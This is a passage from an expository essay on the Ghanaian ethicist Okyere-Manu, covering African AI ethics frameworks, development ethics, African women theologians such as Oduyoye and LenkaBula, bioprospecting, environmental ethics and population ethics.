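Other writers draw on the thought of one people instead of claiming to speak for a whole continent. *AI4people* (2024) approaches AI ethics through the traditional philosophy of the Ga, a people of Ghana, and Inusah (2025), in *Rethinking AI ethics through an Akan ontology*, turns to the Akan. Okyere-Manu took the same approach in her papers on cohabitation and ancestors. A framework for one people is easier to check against what its members believe, but a company that sells the same system in thirty countries would need some way to combine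 many such frameworks.

Yilma doesn't discuss Okyere-Manu's own arguments and cites her book only for Metz's definition of African values. Much of the criticism wouldn't apply to her chapter anyway, because the norms about sex that Ugar reports are specific enough to use. Yilma's doubt about speaking for all of Africa affects her most.

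## Development, women thinkers and the environment: her work since 2023

### Development and who decides it

In *Contemporary Development Ethics from an African Perspective* (2023), Okyere-Manu, Morgan and Nwosimiri took up the question of which changes make people's lives better. This wider question in development ethics includes whether a community should welcome a new machine. A rise in national income isn't enough to answer it, because average income can go up while some people lose their land.

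The emigration of medical staff, one of the book's subjects, helps show what African ethics might add. Suppose Ghana pays to train a nurse, who then takes a better-paid job in London. Someone who puts individual freedom first will say she may work where she likes, while a communitarian will say she owes something to the people who raised and trained her. Menkiti would hold her to that obligation more strictly than Gyekye would, but neither settles how much she owes, or whether a government that pays its nurses badly has a right to demand it.

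The book also deals with the Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen aims that United Nations members adopted in 2015. Governments negotiated the goals, so people living in a village that a project will transform may have had no say in what counts as success.

In *African ethics as a conduit to development*, one contributor thinks African ethics already answers that problem with a principle of participation, by which all members of a community take part in its affairs. The contributor calls this the "gist of democracy", believes it can help build democratic states, and urges communities to return to such values. The chapter is a desk study, so it can show that the ideal exists but not how often communities lived up to it. A practice that works in a village meeting also needs substantial redesign before a country can use it.

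The word "all" is more questionable. A year later, Okyere-Manu and Lushombo wrote that in most cultural settings women's voices went unheard on important issues, including decisions affecting women themselves. If they are right, the "all" who took part did not include women, which is close to what Okyere-Manu and Konyana had said about *umuntu* in 2018.

### The Circle and its matriarchs

*African Women's Liberating Philosophies, Theologies, and Ethics* (2024) is about scholars who set out to make African women's voices heard. The Circle of Concerned African Women Theologians is a pan-African network that supports research by women of different churches and religions. Its leading founder was the Ghanaian theologian Mercy Amba Oduyoye. According to The Christian Century, an American magazine, she began to imagine such a gathering in the 1970s, and an international committee helped her plan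 it. The Circle launched in Accra in 1989.

Oduyoye traced the idea to a departmental meeting with ten male colleagues. Someone asked her to bring tea for everybody, but another person brought it. She went home wondering how many other African women were the only woman among male theologians. The Circle wanted a branch in every African country, so that women could write about their own experience of religion and culture. Men had been writing African theology on behalf of everyone, and Oduyoye and her colleagues wanted a theology with two wings, male and female.

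Okyere-Manu and Lushombo acknowledge a substantial literature on the Circle as a movement, citing half a dozen examples, but say that scholars haven't adequately examined the ethics and philosophy behind the work of its "matriarchs", or pioneering members. They argue that readers have treated these women as theologians and activists, and have seldom asked what moral theory they held or whether it was a good one.

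The complaint has some outside support. Omotoso and Adomako Ampofo (2025), introducing an issue of the journal *Feminist Africa*, write that global philosophy has downplayed African feminist ethics, although scholars in several fields have long worked on it. In the same issue, Omotoso (2025) names Oduyoye and the Kenyan scholar Hannah Kinoti, both subjects of the 2024 book, as proponents of a feminist ethics rooted in theology. So at least other African feminists know the matriarchs as ethicists, and the neglect seems worst among philosophers elsewhere.

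The editors chose thirteen women, most of them African. They also included Katie Geneva Cannon, an American founding member of the Circle, and dedicated the book to her. The first part is about liberation from oppression, the second about community and the environment, and the third about reading the Bible. The editors wanted to celebrate the matriarchs and also to find gaps in their work. Those aims can conflict, especially as several contributors belong to the Circle and its current coordinator, Musa Dube, wrote the afterword and is the subject of two chapters.

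Lushombo's chapter is a sympathetic but critical reading of Bernadette Mbuy-Beya, a Congolese theologian who sees "social motherhood" as a remedy for women's oppression. By this she means the many ways women sustain and change life around them, whether or not they have given birth. Under this idea, the childless aunt who brings up her sister's children would get full credit, although the Akan conditions for ancestorhood exclude her. Lushombo acknowledges that people can abuse the ideal of motherhood. A family could, for example, praise the aunt as a mother and leave her with all the work.

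### Which traditions to keep

In their introduction, Okyere-Manu and Lushombo explain women's position using the Nigerian writer Molara Ogundipe's six "mountains" on the African woman's back. These are foreign intrusion, the heritage of tradition, her "backwardness" (meaning poverty and ignorance), race, male domination and women's own negative image of themselves. Ogundipe blames the backwardness on colonialism and its after-effects. She also thinks women should overcome their social disabilities without waiting for men to share power. That advice treats women as capable of acting, but a confident wife may still have no legal claim to her field.

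The first two mountains imply different remedies. If colonial rule caused most of the harm, by replacing women's political institutions with men's, communities might recover fairer practices from their past. The editors cite Amadiume and others who found that women in precolonial societies could be farmers, market owners, priestesses and political leaders. Ogundipe, however, holds that traditional society regarded men as superior. Both accounts can be true, since a society may have had powerful priestesses and still passed land only to sons. Recommending a return to tradition is therefore unhelpful without specifying which tradition.

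Nobuntu Penxa-Matholeni, writing on Oduyoye in the same book, uses the Ghanaian image of the sankofa bird, which turns back to pick up something valuable that it has left behind. The Circle also used the image in the title of *Sankofa*, a West African collection and one of three regional volumes it commissioned for its planned return to Ghana in July 2024. The collection invokes Nwanyeruwa, who led Nigerian women in an uprising in 1929. The bird illustrates selective recovery well, but the image provides no test for deciding what to recover.

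Okyere-Manu's own writing shows why such a test matters. In 2015 she defended the rites of Akan marriage because they protect both partners. In 2024 she and Lushombo listed *lobola*, the giving of bride price, among the practices that demean women, along with polygamy, forced female circumcision and men's dominant right to inherit land. *Lobola* is a southern African term and Akan marriage payments work differently, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. Still, a groom's gifts to the bride's family help make an Akan marriage formal. She could reconcile the positions by keeping the families' role as witnesses and guarantors but reducing the payment to a token, which would also answer her 2015 complaint about what families demand of young men.

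### Her chapter on Puleng LenkaBula

Okyere-Manu's chapter in the 2024 book is about Puleng LenkaBula, who taught theological ethics at the University of South Africa (Unisa) and in 2021 became the first woman to lead it. Okyere-Manu calls her a "second-generation matriarch of the Circle" and finds four themes in her work: economic and environmental justice, poverty, human suffering and the brokenness of society, and gender stereotypes.

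She traces LenkaBula's idea of justice to the belief that every human being bears God's image and so has a dignity that others must respect. For LenkaBula, any belief, institution, market or policy that dehumanises people therefore has to change. This belief connects her work on subjects that seem unrelated. In 2002 LenkaBula attributed the sexual abuse of children in South Africa to gender injustice, patriarchy and abusive readings of scripture. In 2005 she warned churches against reconciling too easily after apartheid, because black women in particular had not yet received justice.

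Landman (2026) observes in *Ecological justice in the work of Puleng LenkaBula* that Okyere-Manu's chapter is mainly descriptive. Landman, who is herself based at Unisa, mentions no point on which Okyere-Manu disagrees with LenkaBula. A descriptive chapter is useful because very little has been written about LenkaBula's academic work, and even the Circle's own books on ecology seldom quote her. But the editors had promised a critical assessment of the matriarchs, and LenkaBula's arguments are definite enough to deserve one.

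LenkaBula's doctoral thesis of 2006 is about bioprospecting, the search for plants and local knowledge that companies can turn into products. Suppose healers have long treated fever with a certain root. A foreign drug company hears of it, isolates the active compound and patents a medicine, and the healers get nothing. LenkaBula compares this with *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that Africa's land was empty and belonged to nobody. In her view, the international agreement on intellectual property known as TRIPS does something similar, because it lets companies treat what communities hold in common as unowned until a company claims it.

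The comparison is apt as far as ownership goes, but the losses differ. A farmer driven off her land can't farm it, whereas healers can usually go on using their root after someone has patented a drug made from it. They lose a share of the profits, recognition, and perhaps the chance to sell a similar medicine. That is still an injustice, but payment and consent could do much to correct it, which is not true of most stolen land. LenkaBula prefers the African Model Law, a template for national legislation, as a remedy because it supports local communities, women and ecological life.

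### From human dignity to the rest of nature

According to Okyere-Manu, LenkaBula's ethics centres on the belief that human beings bear the image of God. This belief is an incomplete basis for environmental ethics. If justice rests on it, a forest matters only because people need it, and a company that destroyed a plant nobody used would wrong no one.

LenkaBula's work offers other ways to close the gap. According to Landman, she holds that God declared the whole of creation good and does not exist "outside and apart from the web of life". In a 2008 article, she also widened the maxim behind ubuntu (*botho* in the Sotho and Tswana languages) to say that a human being is human through other human beings, the self, the physical environment and God.

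The wider maxim still describes how human beings become human, so a critic could say that nature remains a means to a human end, despite the article's title, "Beyond anthropocentricity". LenkaBula's best answer would be that a relationship requires valuing the other for more than one's own benefit. Someone who keeps a friend only for self-improvement isn't much of a friend, and the same may hold for someone who values a river only for what it does for him. This answer is easier to accept for people and animals, which can fare well or badly from their own point of view, than for rivers. Her belief in a creator extends it to rivers, but only for readers who share that belief.

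Okyere-Manu's own earlier work provides an objection. In 2018 she and Konyana had concluded that the person in the maxim is male. If so, adding the environment to the maxim does not correct this original fault, and a village could protect its forest while the men decide who may gather firewood there. LenkaBula would surely reject such an arrangement, since she treats gender justice and ecological justice as inseparable and even objects to masculine language for God. She would presumably reply, as Oelofsen and Molefe did, that the men are violating ubuntu rather than applying it.

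Landman also notes that more recent African ecofeminists, who link the exploitation of women to that of the earth, stress women's ownership of land more than LenkaBula, who concentrated on plants and other commons. This matters for women like the wives in Okyere-Manu and Konyana's paper, because stopping a company from taking control of a plant does not decide who in a household controls a field.

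The LenkaBula chapter is the best-documented example of Okyere-Manu's environmental ethics, though in it she mostly explains LenkaBula's ideas. Kenosi Molato wrote the 2024 book's general chapter on the environmental ethics of African women theologians, and the views on animals in the thesis she supervised are Morgan's. CIWF lists her among its academic "visionaries", a label that appears in the web address of her profile. The profile covers her posts, books and awards but contains no statement about animals or farming, so the listing is not evidence of her views on either.

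### Population ethics

Okyere-Manu and Mwipikeni's *An African Approach to Population Ethics* (2026), the latest of her edited books, again covers both gender and the environment. Springer scheduled it for July 2026. Her co-editor, Peter Mwipikeni, lectures in ethics and philosophy at her university. The accompanying note on Okyere-Manu presents development ethics as the field that includes all her other interests, from women and indigenous knowledge to migration and technology. It lists her as an associate professor in the School of Arts, although the 2023 and 2024 books list her as a professor. The earlier notes may have used a shortened form of the title.

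Population ethics is the study of whether people have a duty to have children, how many people there should be, and what the living owe to those not yet born. The publisher describes the book as a shift from "Western, individualistic models" to indigenous communal ethics. "Individualistic" suits the view that each couple has a right to choose the size of its family, but it fits total utilitarianism, the best-known Western theory, less well. Total utilitarianism judges populations by the sum of everyone's well-being and gives the individual less weight than most theories do. As the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out, it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. An argument for an African alternative may therefore succeed against one of these views but not the other.

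One of the thirteen chapters in *An African Approach to Population Ethics* is about the tension between procreation as a duty and as an individual right. The Akan conditions for becoming an ancestor show where the duty might come from, since a family needs descendants to continue. The duty falls far more heavily on women, who carry the pregnancies. The duty also looks weaker than it once did. A proverb praising large families was sensible advice for keeping a lineage alive when many children died young, but it may be bad advice where most children survive and land is short. Another chapter reconsiders Akan proverbs on fertility in light of modern population problems.

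Communal ethics doesn't by itself favour large families. Many African thinkers count ancestors and the unborn as members of the community along with the living. A couple who have a sixth child add a member, but if the family's land can't support six, they may be failing later members. A writer needs facts about food, land and climate, as well as a moral theory, to argue from communal ethics for a particular number of children.

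Those facts are in dispute, and the chapter titles suggest that the contributors approach them differently. One sets a population boom against scarce resources in Malawi, while two others put global capitalism at the centre. Both explanations can be correct at different scales. In a district where families divide the same fields among more heirs in each generation, the number of births matters a great deal. It has mattered much less to global warming so far, because the average African is responsible for only a small fraction of the emissions of the average American. Asking poor women in Malawi to have fewer children for the sake of the world's climate would burden people who have done very little to cause the problem.
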